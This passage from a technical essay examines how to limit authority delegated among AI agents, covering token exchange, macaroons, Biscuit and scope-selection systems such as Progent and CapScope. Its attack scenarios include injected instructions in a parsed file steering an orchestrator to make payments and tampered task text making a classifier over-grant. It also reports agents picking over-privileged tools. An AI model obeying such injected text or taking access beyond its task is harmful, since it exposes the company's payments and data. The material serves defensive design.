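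Delegation alone doesn't determine how much authority the agent gets. In a demonstration by the software company Red Hat, an agent's effective permissions are the intersection of the user's permissions and its own. A user called Bob can open three of five documents: the finance, administration and public ones. He delegates to a summarising agent that has access to finance and engineering. Finance is the only department they share, so the agent can open only the finance and public documents for him. Another agent has access to every department, but it can't open the personnel document for Bob because he couldn't open it himself. A request made without a user fails.

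In a chain of agents, the rule needs a third term:

effective authority = user's permissions ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ what the parent passed on

The ceiling is the most that the company allows an agent to hold in any task. Suppose the analyst passes on everything she has, and each agent below her passes on only what the next one needs. (How anyone knows what the next one needs is a problem for the following section.)

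| Agent | Passed on by the parent | Agent's ceiling | Effective authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The analyst's five permissions | invoices:read, invoices:write, suppliers:read, payments:execute, mail:send | invoices:read, invoices:write, suppliers:read, payments:execute |
| Reader | invoices:read | invoices:read | invoices:read |
| Checker | suppliers:read | suppliers:read | suppliers:read |
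| Parser | One attached file | file:read | None beyond that file |

The orchestrator can't send mail because the analyst isn't permitted to, and it can't read the payroll because its own ceiling doesn't allow it. It ends up with four permissions, and the reader and the checker have one each.

The parser's ceiling is file:read, which isn't among the analyst's five permissions, so a program that only compared names would return an empty set. But the checker can already open supplier records with their attachments. It could give the parser the file's contents, or the company could define access to a single attachment as part of suppliers:read. Either way, the parser can't pay anyone, change an invoice or send mail.

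### An identity for each agent

The company can apply a ceiling only if it knows which agent is asking. An administrator can't set up a password for the parser, because nobody knows in advance that the parser will exist. The checker could give the parser a password, but then the checker could use it to pose as the parser.

Workload attestation identifies a running program by facts that the machine can establish about it, so the program doesn't need a shared secret. SPIFFE, an open standard for giving software identities, is a common basis for this. An administrator registers a description of each kind of program, such as the container image it runs from and the system account it runs under. When a new process starts, it requests an identity from a trusted service on the same machine. The service gets the facts about the process from the operating system or the container platform, not from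 the process itself, and compares them with the registered descriptions. If they match, it issues a short-lived certificate containing a name such as spiffe://company.example/parser.

This suits agents that appear unexpectedly, because the administrator can register parsers as a type before any task needs one. But attestation distinguishes processes, and an agent doesn't always have its own. If a framework runs the checker and the parser as two conversations with a model inside one program, both get the same certificate, and the company can't apply a separate ceiling to the parser unless it runs the parser in its own process or container.

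Red Hat uses SPIFFE identities and deploys each agent separately. It can deploy the same summarising agent twice under different names, once with access to personnel documents and once with access to finance and engineering. The surrounding infrastructure holds the tokens and checks permissions, so the agents have no tokens to leak and need no permission-checking code, and a development team can use whatever agent it likes.

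### Tokens that only their holder can use

If agents carry bearer tokens, an identity is of limited use because a thief can copy and use the tokens. The usual remedy is to bind the token to a cryptographic key. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), a draft on describing agents in tokens, builds on an existing standard for this, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP).

With DPoP, the agent generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token, in a field named "cnf" for confirmation. For every request, the agent uses its private key to sign a short statement containing the address it is calling, the type of request and the time. The service checks this signature against the fingerprint and refuses the request if they don't match, so a copy of the token is useless without the private key.

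How well key binding protects a token depends on how the company starts its agents. If the private key is in an environment variable, a sub-agent may inherit a copy, and the token is then no longer bound to one holder. Key binding also does not help against prompt injection, because an agent that follows instructions in a malicious file signs the resulting request with its own key, and the signature is valid.

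### Token exchange

Jones and colleagues define token exchange as one request to the authorization server and one response. Suppose the orchestrator is about to start the reader.

1. The orchestrator proves its identity to the server and sends its own access token as the "subject token", which represents the person on whose behalf it is asking. Here that person is the analyst.
2. In the same request, it sends an "actor token" that identifies the reader, asks for the scope invoices:read, and names the invoice service as the place where the reader will use the new token.
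3. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy. The subject token may contain a field named "may_act", which identifies a party that has permission to act for the analyst, and the server can check the reader against it.
4. The server returns a new token with its type and lifetime. If the scope differs from the one the orchestrator asked for, the response must include the scope it actually granted.
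5. The reader presents the new token to the invoice service.

Leaving out the expiry time, the new token would contain roughly this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.company.example",
  "aud": "https://invoices.company.example",
  "sub": "analyst",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "reader",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The "sub" field holds the subject, and "act" holds the actor. The outer "act" identifies the reader, which is using the token now, and the inner "act" identifies the orchestrator, which acted before it. Each delegation adds another layer, so the oldest actor is the most deeply nested.

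Some optional parts of token exchange matter a great deal for agents. If the orchestrator leaves out the actor token, the server can issue only an impersonation token. If the server doesn't require the requester to prove its identity, anyone who has stolen one token can trade it for others. Listing several scopes and services in one request is also risky, because the request covers every combination of them. If the orchestrator requests read and write access at both the invoice service and the payment system, it asks for all four combinations, even if it needs only two.

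It is safer for the orchestrator to make the exchange and give the reader only the new token. In the main example that Jones and colleagues give, a service receives a user's token and exchanges it for one that works at another service behind it. If the reader did the same, it would first receive the orchestrator's token with all four permissions, and nothing in the exchange would stop it from using that token instead. Having the orchestrator request the new token complicates key binding, because DPoP normally binds a token to the key of whoever requests it. The server would need some way to bind the new token to the reader's key.

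The standard doesn't guarantee that the new token is narrower. Jones and colleagues mention a narrower scope as one possible outcome and leave the decision to the server's policy. Miller (2026) criticises this in *Zero-Trust Intent Protocol (ZTIP)*, a draft for a competing design, because a server could issue a token with more permissions than the old one without breaking the protocol. A company that wants the intersection rule has to configure its server to apply it.

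### What earlier actors count for

Jones and colleagues require a service that receives the token to base its access decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors, recorded in the nested "act" field, "are informational only". The invoice service may record that the orchestrator came before the reader, but it mustn't allow or refuse the request for that reason.

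The intersection rule can work within this restriction. When the server exchanges a token, it can intersect the old token's scope with the new agent's ceiling and write the result into the new token's scope, which is a top-level field. The old scope already reflects every limit from further up the chain, so nobody has to recheck the earlier actors. If the parser's token doesn't contain payments:execute, no later exchange starting from that token can add it.

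The nested list of actors isn't enough on its own to enforce policies about who took part. Suppose the company requires that no agent approve a payment it proposed. The payment system would have to look for the approving agent among the earlier actors, which the standard forbids. The company could instead keep a separate record of who proposed each payment, or have the authorization server refuse the exchange.

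Jones and colleagues don't explain the restriction, but the way tokens are issued suggests a reason. The authorization server signs the token as a whole, and the earlier actors sign nothing. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, another draft, points out that a service reading the chain therefore depends on the current issuer to have preserved it faithfully. This only partly justifies the restriction, because the service also relies on that issuer for the user's name and the scope. The reason is more convincing when a token has passed through several issuers, each of which copied the chain from the one before.

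Developers don't always follow the restriction. Red Hat cites RFC 8693 for its nested tokens, but its policy engine intersects the permissions of every party in the chain. In its example, a user, Alice, has access to engineering and finance. She delegates to a summarising agent with access to the same two departments, and that agent delegates to a reviewing agent with access to engineering and administration. The engine correctly leaves only engineering, but it has to read the earlier actors to reach that result.

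The demonstration also reverses the standard's order of names, making the agent the subject and placing the user innermost. A service that followed RFC 8693 would treat the reviewing agent as the user everyone was working for, and the summarising agent as the current actor. It would treat Alice as an earlier actor and ignore her, although her permissions are supposed to limit the whole chain. This does no harm within the demonstration, because Red Hat wrote both the tokens and the engine that reads them, but it would matter as soon as somebody connected a service from another supplier.

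### Macaroons

An agent can also narrow a token without contacting a server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a capability token, a credential that contains its own limits and to which a holder can add more. Like a web cookie, a macaroon works for whoever presents it, but only under the conditions written into it.

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions that the authors call caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message and produces a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, and nobody can work back from the value to the key. The service that issues the macaroon picks a secret key K and computes

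s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

For each caveat, it then uses the previous value as the key for the next one:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The macaroon contains only the last value in this chain. Suppose the invoice service gives the orchestrator a macaroon with the caveat "operation is read or write" and the value s₁. To create a token for the reader, the orchestrator adds the caveat "operation is read", computes s₂ with s₁ as the key, and passes on the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₁.

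Because the reader has s₂, it can add a third caveat in the same way, for instance to restrict a token to one supplier's invoices. It can't remove "operation is read", because a macaroon without that caveat needs s₁ as its signature, and the reader can't compute s₁ from s₂. It can't rewrite the caveat either, because the signature would no longer match. Adding a caveat such as "operation is write" would make the token useless, because a request must satisfy every caveat and no request is both a read and a write.

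When the reader presents the macaroon, the invoice service uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the final value with the signature. It then checks each caveat against the request. Only the issuing service can verify the macaroon, because doing so requires K, and anyone who has K can also create macaroons with no caveats. A company with separate systems for invoices, suppliers and payments would need a macaroon for each, or one central service to verify them all.

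A caveat can also require evidence from another party. Birgisson and colleagues call this a third-party caveat and regard it as their main innovation. The orchestrator could add a caveat that requires the company's login service to confirm that the caller is the reader. To do so, the orchestrator chooses a fresh key and puts two encrypted copies in the caveat, one for the login service to open and one for the invoice service. The reader goes to the login service, which checks its identity and uses the key to create a second macaroon as proof. The invoice service recovers the same key from its own copy and verifies the proof, so the two services never need to communicate. A copied macaroon is of little use to a thief who can't obtain the proof. A stolen proof is useful only briefly if the login service makes each one expire within seconds.

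Caveats can restrict only what somebody thought to mention. Birgisson and colleagues consider a storage service that at first allows only reading and later adds deletion. Older macaroons may contain no caveat about operations, because reading was the only one when they were issued, so they would now let their holders delete files. Hardy's compiler went wrong in much the same way when it gained a permission after it was written. Birgisson and colleagues recommend that the service refuse the new operation to all older macaroons.

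The macaroons paper concedes that the design's only real advantages over earlier systems based on public-key certificates are efficiency and ease of adoption. The measured difference in efficiency was large. On the test server, one HMAC computation took 2.8 microseconds, an RSA signature took 458, and generating a new RSA key pair took 54,000. In the Python prototype, adding a caveat took about 55 microseconds and verifying a macaroon about 96. These figures are more than ten years old, and newer signature methods are much faster than RSA, so the gap is probably smaller today.

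Adoption proved harder. In *Macaroons*, a set of slides on using macaroons as OAuth tokens, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them and describes the most common library as quirky and not widely liked.

### Biscuit

Biscuit is a newer capability token that uses public-key signatures, so any service can verify it. The issuer has a private root key and publishes the matching public key. The token's first block contains the basic rights, and each later block adds restrictions. Every block's signature covers the block's contents and the public key for the next block.

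To add a block, a holder needs the private key that matches the public key in the last block. The orchestrator would use that key to sign a block containing a new restriction and a new public key, then give the reader only the new private key. The reader can add more blocks, but it can't replace the restriction with a milder one, because it would need the old private key to sign the replacement. Any service with the root public key can check the whole chain, but it can't create tokens with that key, as it could with a macaroon's secret key. This would suit the reconciliation, where the invoice and payment systems could accept the same token without either having a secret that it could misuse at the other.

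Biscuit expresses rights and restrictions in a small logic language. The first block might grant the right to read and write several files, and a later block might add a check that passes only if the request is to read one particular file. Every check in every block must pass. A holder cannot gain a new right by adding it in a later block, because the service evaluates its own policies using the facts in the first block. In the documentation's example, a token with four rights is 249 bytes, or 385 bytes with an added check that limits it to reading one file.

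The Biscuit library for Haskell also lets a holder seal a token so that nobody can add further blocks. Sealing stops the parser from narrowing the token, but the parser could still give another program an exact copy unless key binding prevents it.

Biscuit has more institutional backing than macaroons ever had. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Biscuit* lists a creation review in February 2025, the release of version 6.0.0 that June and a progress review in July 2026.

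### Exchange compared with offline narrowing

| | Online exchange | Offline narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The server can refuse each delegation and apply the new agent's ceiling | The holder decides, and the issuer needn't learn that a new agent exists |
| Latency | A network round trip for each new token | Microseconds of computation |
| Revocation | The standard doesn't tie the new token to the old one | A service that rejects the original can reject everything derived from it |
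| Trust | Services rely on the authorization server for the scope and the list of actors | Services rely on the issuer's key and on each holder to add suitable limits |

A macaroon or a Biscuit enforces only part of the intersection rule. It guarantees that the child gets no more than its parent, but not that the child stays within its own ceiling. If the orchestrator passes its token to the parser without adding restrictions, the signatures are still valid and the parser gets all of the orchestrator's permissions. With a token exchange, the server can limit the new token to the parser's ceiling, whatever the orchestrator requests. A company that prefers offline tokens can have the service check the caller's ceiling at the time of the request, but the service then needs to know which agent is calling and what its ceiling is.

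Latency is seldom a good reason to choose between them. The reconciliation has three delegations between agents in nine hours. Even if the orchestrator started one sub-agent for each of 10,000 invoices and every exchange took 50 milliseconds, the exchanges would add a little over eight minutes. Adding 10,000 caveats at the speed of the 2014 prototype would take about half a second. Reliability is probably a more serious concern, because if the authorization server fails at three in the morning, the orchestrator can't get tokens for new sub-agents until somebody repairs it.

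Withdrawing access works differently in the two designs. Jones and colleagues describe token exchange as a one-time event that leaves the old token valid. Extending the old token doesn't extend the new one, and each implementation decides whether revoking the old token affects the new one. If the company revoked the orchestrator's token during the night, the reader might keep working. A service that stores macaroon root keys in a database can delete one key to invalidate the original macaroon and every macaroon derived from it, since they all depend on that key. Revoking only the reader's version is harder. Biscuit's developers say that revocation needs external records and isn't one of the project's goals.

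Offline tokens also contain less information about who did what. A macaroon doesn't record who added a caveat, so an investigator can see that the token was limited to reading but not whether the orchestrator or the reader limited it. An exchange produces a list of actors, and the server can log each one. For the reconciliation, I might call this decisive if the list could be verified independently, but its accuracy depends on the issuer.

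A company can also combine the two designs. Madden describes macaroons that serve as ordinary OAuth tokens, with the scope, recipient, expiry time and key binding as caveats. An authorization server issues the first token, and agents narrow it from there.

### What narrowing leaves open

Both designs assume that somebody can tell whether one scope is narrower than another. This is easy for a list of permissions, since removing something from a list makes it narrower. Other limits need their own rules, and Miller gives some of them. A child's lists of actions, kinds of data and tools must be subsets of its parent's, and its token can't expire later than its parent's. For rate limits, neither the number of operations nor the resulting rate can exceed the parent's. If the orchestrator may make 100 payments an hour, it can't give a sub-agent 10 payments a minute, because that would amount to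 600 an hour.

Two of Miller's rules have awkward results. A child can't have a type of limit that its parent lacks, so an orchestrator without a rate limit can't impose one on a sub-agent, even though this would narrow the sub-agent's authority. A child also inherits the parent's value for any field its scope omits, so a developer who writes the shortest valid scope passes on the most authority, as with the sub-agent files in today's coding agents.

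No general rule can settle cases that depend on what the permissions mean. For example, it depends on the company's systems whether suppliers:read covers reading one attachment, or whether invoices:write includes the right to read. For fields whose values have no agreed ordering, Miller requires the child's value to be identical to the parent's, which is safe but prevents any narrowing.

Comparing each sub-agent with its parent also misses what several sub-agents can do together. An orchestrator that may make one payment a day could start ten sub-agents and give each the same right. Each sub-agent would pass the test, but together they could make ten payments a day. To prevent this, some component has to keep a shared count. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes a system called Bounded Agents that does this by tracking budgets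 and session history.

The parent orchestrator keeps its own broad token, so it still has four permissions after giving the reader one. If the parser can send the orchestrator a message that it acts on, the parser's transitive reach is those four permissions and its own file. The intersection rule removed only mail:send from that reach. Narrow tokens for sub-agents reduce what an attacker can do directly, but protecting the payment system also requires taking payments:execute away from the orchestrator while it doesn't need it.

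Finally, narrowing permissions doesn't determine who may delegate or how often. A chain of 50 delegations could satisfy every rule so far if each one narrowed the permissions slightly. Miller recommends at most eight layers, counting the user's original statement. The chain from the analyst to the parser has three. The "may_act" field in token exchange can restrict who acts for the user, but it identifies particular parties, which is difficult when the model creates sub-agents during the run.

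### Proposals for verifiable chains

Several drafts from 2026 are meant to make the list of actors more trustworthy. All are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire within six months unless someone renews them, and none is a standard. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* proposes a common structure for the "act" field across several token types, including a label for the type of actor. *OAuth Actor Receipts* adds signed evidence of earlier delegations, so that a service no longer has to trust the issuer's account of them.

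*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. A company may not want to reveal the names of all its internal agents to an outside service, but the service can't apply a policy to undisclosed actors. The four authors work at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefonica and Aryaka, which suggests some interest from large companies. The draft dates from June and expires on 17 December 2026.

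Miller goes further and has every delegating party sign its own layer. The analyst signs a statement of what she wants, the orchestrator wraps it in a signed layer for the checker, and the checker wraps that in another for the parser. A service can then verify each step and check that the scope never grew. The number of signatures it has to verify grows in proportion to the length of the chain. The draft is an individual submission with an original expiry date of 29 October 2026, and Miller leaves open which part of the standards body should take it up.

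Miller's draft also ties the token to the user's intent. The user's statement is a structured record, and the token carries a hash of it, a short value that changes if anyone alters the record. In one example, a user authorises a single transfer per day of at most $500 to an approved supplier. A request for a larger transfer would fail even if the token's scope covered transfers in general. But under the draft, services are to ignore constraints they don't recognise unless their own policy requires otherwise, so a payment system that didn't recognise the $500 limit could let the larger transfer through. Instructions in a malicious file could also lead the agent to request a $499 transfer to an approved supplier, which is within the stated intent.

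Other researchers focus on the authority itself rather than the evidence for it. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS and AIP. CAPMAS selects a scope based on the meaning of the task, then narrows it with macaroons. AIP uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to particular calls. Zhou and Zhang note that a language model may help select the scope. The macaroon would then reliably prevent a sub-agent from exceeding the scope, but it couldn't correct a scope that the model had set too wide.

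*Overlaying Governance* argues against relying on tokens at all, because their contents can't change once they are issued. It proposes storing delegations in a central graph of relationships between users, agents and resources. Each delegation can carry conditions, such as an expiry after ten seconds or a requirement for secure hardware, which the system checks at every request. A request must satisfy both the company's existing rules and the delegation, so a company can add the scheme without rewriting those rules. The paper supports this with formal proofs and benchmarks on large synthetic models. The benchmarks can show that the method is fast enough, but not how well it would work with a real company's permissions.

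These methods all record or limit delegation, so they miss the indirect route, in which an injected instruction in the parser's report leads the orchestrator to make a payment with its own token. Every signature in the chain from the analyst to the orchestrator would be valid, and the parser wouldn't appear in the chain.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider how agents themselves should handle requests. They offer a conceptual framework that they hope will inform future protocols. They warn that as chains grow longer, agents that comply with any request short of a clear violation will pass along misunderstandings and harmful requests without examining them. They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them, and they call for stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as financial trades.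 In the reconciliation, the orchestrator would question a payment request it found in a parser's report. A token cannot guarantee this, because it depends on the model's judgement.

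## Deciding the minimum scope when the task unfolds as it runs

A narrow token is useful only if someone can decide how narrow it should be. The intersection rule caps the checker's permissions, but within that cap someone must still decide that the checker needs to read supplier records but not change them. Booth and colleagues raise this difficulty with least privilege: the minimum scope is hard to set in advance when the agent chooses its steps during the run.

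The permissions also depend on how the agent goes about the task. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to write a report from approved records. It could process the records locally, or it could retrieve a larger dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Both plans may produce an equally good report. The hosted plan may need every permission it asks for, so a reviewer who looks only for unused permissions will find nothing wrong with it, even though the data never had to leave the company. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent look for an adequate plan π that satisfies

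A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the agent already has. The agent would ask for more only if it found no such plan.

Agents don't reliably choose the plan that needs less access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough. According to the paper, this happens because access controls take effect only when the agent acts, so the model gets no information about privilege while planning.

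Even a fixed set of operations may have no single minimum scope. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, counting one grant as smaller than another only if it allows some of the other's operations and nothing else. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business data, had several minimal grants, none of which contained another. For Google the figure was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, so these rates don't show how often a working agent has the problem.

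One of Xu's examples is reading project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The scope "bigquery" permits 286 methods across 10 services, including some that write data, while "cloud-platform.read-only" permits 565 methods across 27 services but can't change anything. A company more worried about damage should prefer the read-only scope, and one more worried about leaks should probably prefer "bigquery", so someone has to decide which risk matters more before an algorithm can choose between them.

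### Fixed ceilings and predictions from the task

The simplest method is a fixed ceiling. An administrator lists the permissions for each role, and the system grants an agent its role's full list for every task. Nothing in a malicious file can change the list, but the agent also keeps permissions that a task doesn't need. A finance agent that may make payments, for example, can still make them when asked only to summarise invoices. Many agent frameworks are looser still. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several and found that they control which tools a model can see but by default don't authorise each call. With that default, a ceiling on the tool list doesn't restrict how the agent uses a permitted tool.

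A model can read the task and choose which permissions within the ceiling to grant. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) trains a small language model to estimate how likely a task is to need each of 15 permissions. The system grants a permission if the estimate passes a threshold and the ceiling for the user's department includes it. The threshold ranges from 0.4 for the least dangerous permissions to 0.8 for the most dangerous. A wrong estimate can deny the agent a permission it needs or grant one it doesn't.

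*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents with a system called CapScope. Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files the task will read or change and which commands it will run. Ordinary software checks this prediction and fixes it as the limit on permissions for the whole task. When the orchestrator starts a sub-agent, it proposes the sub-agent's permissions, and the software removes any that exceed the limit. One sub-agent can therefore be allowed to edit source code while another, which runs tests, is not. CapScope's weakness is that it makes its prediction before any agent has read the files, which may reveal work that the request didn't mention.

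### Permissions computed from a plan

If the agent first writes a plan, software can calculate the permissions that the plan needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, do this with the scopes that applications already publish. Their system records which methods each scope permits. It then solves an optimisation problem:

minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s)

so that every call in the plan has at least one selected scope that permits it. Here x(s) is 1 if the solver selects scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the best total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods work with more than one scope.

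MiniScope compares the result with what the user has already granted and requests approval for anything missing. It checks each later call against the granted scopes and adds the user's real credentials only after the call passes, so the agent never has access to them. If the plan changes, the solver keeps the existing permissions and searches for the smallest addition to them.

MiniScope's calculation is exact for the plan it receives, but a model writes that plan. If the plan sends a large dataset to an outside service, MiniScope will find the smallest set of permissions for doing so. It also can't stop an attack that stays within a granted scope, such as one that changes the recipient of an email the agent may send. The result also depends on what the solver minimizes. In Xu's BigQuery example, a solver that counts methods would choose "bigquery", the grant that can write data. Xu notes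 that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their minimum is unique.

### Rules on calls and their arguments

A rule can also restrict the arguments of a call. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model drafts rules from the user's task and revises them as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial rules permit only a search for that email. The agent finds that Alice wants a summary of recent messages posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading messages and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits the posting rule to that name.

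Before a revision takes effect, Progent uses a solver, a program that can answer certain logical questions exactly, to check whether the new rules permit calls that the old ones didn't. The system applies narrower rules automatically but needs approval for wider ones. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, no current rule permits that email. The injected text might lead the model to propose a rule that does, but the solver would classify the proposal as an expansion, which needs approval.

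Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. This is safer than listing forbidden calls, because such lists can often be bypassed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports on ShellSieve, a program that used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 command blocklists from GitHub and tested each attempted bypass by running it. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the kind of bypass.

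*Beyond OAuth* (2026) takes the restriction of arguments further. It uses the user's words to derive the specific operations a task implies, including their arguments, and checks each call against them. The paper argues that ordinary scopes apply to a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, and can't express that the amount must come from a particular invoice on another server. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that dividing a task into operations can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

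### How the methods performed

The experiments measured different things, so the results don't give a ranking.

| Experiment | Tasks and models | Excess access or attacks | Effect on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan | 100 synthetic office tasks; RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters | The ceiling removed 27.9% of risk-weighted access; adding the model raised this to 84.4% | 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed |
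| Zhu and colleagues | Synthetic requests for ten real applications; five language models compared with the solver | For requests across several applications, the models' scopes permitted 1.12 to 2.19 times as many methods as the solver's | 1–6% more running time; no completion rate |
| Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks; GPT-4o | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Completion roughly unchanged |
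| Shi and colleagues | ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios; GPT-4o | Successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Completion roughly unchanged |
| Bouras and colleagues | Five Python repairs, with 75 runs per condition; the Pi coding agent | The injected action ran in 3 runs, against 33–47 with other controls | 68 repairs succeeded, against 68–72 |
| *Beyond OAuth* | AgentDojo and an OpenClaw installation | Blocked every adversarial call | Admitted every harmless task |

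Noyan's 84.4% is the reduction from a baseline that gives every task all 15 permissions, which are worth 31 points when the riskiest count three and the least risky count one. The department's ceiling leaves an average of 22.35 points, and adding the classifier leaves 4.85, of which only about half a point is access that the task didn't need. But the figure also rises when the system removes permissions that the task did need, and a system that granted nothing would score 100%, so the 23% of tasks with a missing permission matter as much as the 84.4%. Noyan had decided beforehand that the classifier would be ready for use if it under-granted fewer than 10% of tasks and at least 90% of the permissions it granted were correct, but no setting met both conditions.

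Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model than RoBERTa, withheld needed permissions in 11% of tasks when given six examples in its prompt, compared with 21% for RoBERTa at the same thresholds. But it granted unneeded permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for RoBERTa. Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to how broad the permissions are. A single permission to read databases covers both harmless and highly sensitive data, so even a perfect classifier would have to grant too much or too little.

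The comparison in MiniScope uses models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better. Its findings about products are more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues examined nine connectors that link ChatGPT or Claude to services such as Gmail, and six requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra access let the connector change and delete emails, although the interface described it as read-only.

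Shi and colleagues made their test harder by approving every expansion automatically, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Progent prevents fewer attacks when the model itself is better at resisting injected instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Progent also stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against a group of seven agents, but all seven shared one set of rules, so that test doesn't show whether giving each agent its own scope helps.

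CapScope gives better evidence on separate scopes, because its baselines included policies that applied to the whole task. It reduced the number of successful repairs by at most four out of 75, which could easily be chance. Bouras and colleagues switched off requests for extra permissions, so the result reflects how well the model predicted the needs of five small repairs. An agent working on invoices for nine hours would probably have more unexpected needs.

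### Talking the model into a wide scope

The main objection to these methods is that an attacker who can mislead a working agent may also be able to mislead the model that chooses its permissions. Noyan concedes that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant" if someone has tampered with the task description. All of Noyan's test tasks were harmless, so the 84.4% does not measure how the classifier behaves under attack.

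A fixed ceiling outside the model limits the damage, but the limit can be loose. If an attacker got Noyan's classifier to approve everything, the ceiling would still hold, but the average exposure would rise from 4.85 points to 22.35. A ceiling is most useful for an agent with one narrow job, which orchestrators rarely have. In the reconciliation, it protects the company well against a mistake about the parser, which can never get more than file:read, but does little against a mistake about the orchestrator, whose ceiling includes payments:execute.

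Ceilings can also be wrong. According to Rashidi, every enforcement mechanism in a survey of 39 papers relied on an honest policy author, and none dealt with mistakes in the policy. If an administrator accidentally adds payments:execute to the checker's ceiling, the error affects every run, whereas a model's bad prediction affects only one.

Bouras and colleagues have a better reply, which is to choose the scope before any untrusted text is read. An instruction hidden in a file then arrives too late to affect it. This works only if the user's request contains no untrusted text, and Zhu and colleagues point out that users may paste text from web pages or emails into their prompts. Sub-agents have a similar problem. The checker writes the parser's task description after reading a supplier's record, so a classifier that set the parser's scope from that description could be reading text that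 came from an attacker. CapScope limits this risk by checking the proposed permissions against a ceiling it froze earlier.

Agents are useful because they can respond to what they find, and freezing the scope early limits that ability. But if the scope adapts automatically to everything an agent reads, untrusted text can influence it. The remaining option is to start with a safe scope and decide on each addition separately.

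### Starting narrow and asking for more

The Model Context Protocol recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more when they need them. This can give an agent more total access than planning the whole task in advance, because a scope chosen for one step may fit badly with the next, but that was rare in Xu's test on 23,448 synthetic workflows for Google's services. Requesting permissions step by step reached the minimum for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. The agent's total access still grows during the run unless something removes the permissions it has finished with.

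Zhou and Zhang suggest giving the agent limited access to explore before it commits to a plan. The orchestrator could, for example, read the list of disputed invoices, then either find a plan within its current permissions or make one specific request for more access. They also distinguish between choosing something within a grant and expanding the grant. If a user permits an agent to send a report to the contact at a partner company, the agent can look up the contact, Alice, in a trusted directory. If a document contains a request to copy in Bob, the agent has no authority to add him as a new recipient, however sensible the request looks.

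Progent can automatically answer requests to expand an agent's permissions or leave them to a person. Denying every request gave the best security of the automatic settings but can stop a legitimate task. Approving every request lets more tasks finish at a slightly higher risk. When a person decides, the result depends on what they see and how often they have to review requests.

### Human approval and fatigue

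An ordinary OAuth scope is too broad for approving a specific action. If the analyst agrees to payments:execute, she permits any payment, because the scope has no place for an amount or a recipient. OAuth Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to the standard, lets a program describe the operation in a structured field named "authorization_details". The program can specify a payment of €1,840 to a particular supplier, and the authorization server can show the analyst those details and issue a token that carries them. The payment system must then compare the details with the actual payment, since otherwise the token would work as a general permission.

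This addresses part of the complaint in *Beyond OAuth*, because the approval can cover one operation with its arguments, but only once somebody knows the arguments. The orchestrator determines how much the company owes only after comparing the invoices with the supplier records, perhaps at two in the morning. The analyst would have to approve the payment then, or set a limit in advance loose enough to cover amounts she doesn't know yet.

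Frequent requests also wear people down. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, and between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. For a user simulated by a language model, grouping methods by scope cut confirmations to a quarter of the number needed when each method required its own approval. Shi and colleagues report that 6% of rule changes in their AgentDojo tests were expansions that needed approval. Even at that low rate, if the reconciliation produced 500 rule changes overnight, the analyst would have 30 requests waiting in the morning, or the agents would have woken her for each one.

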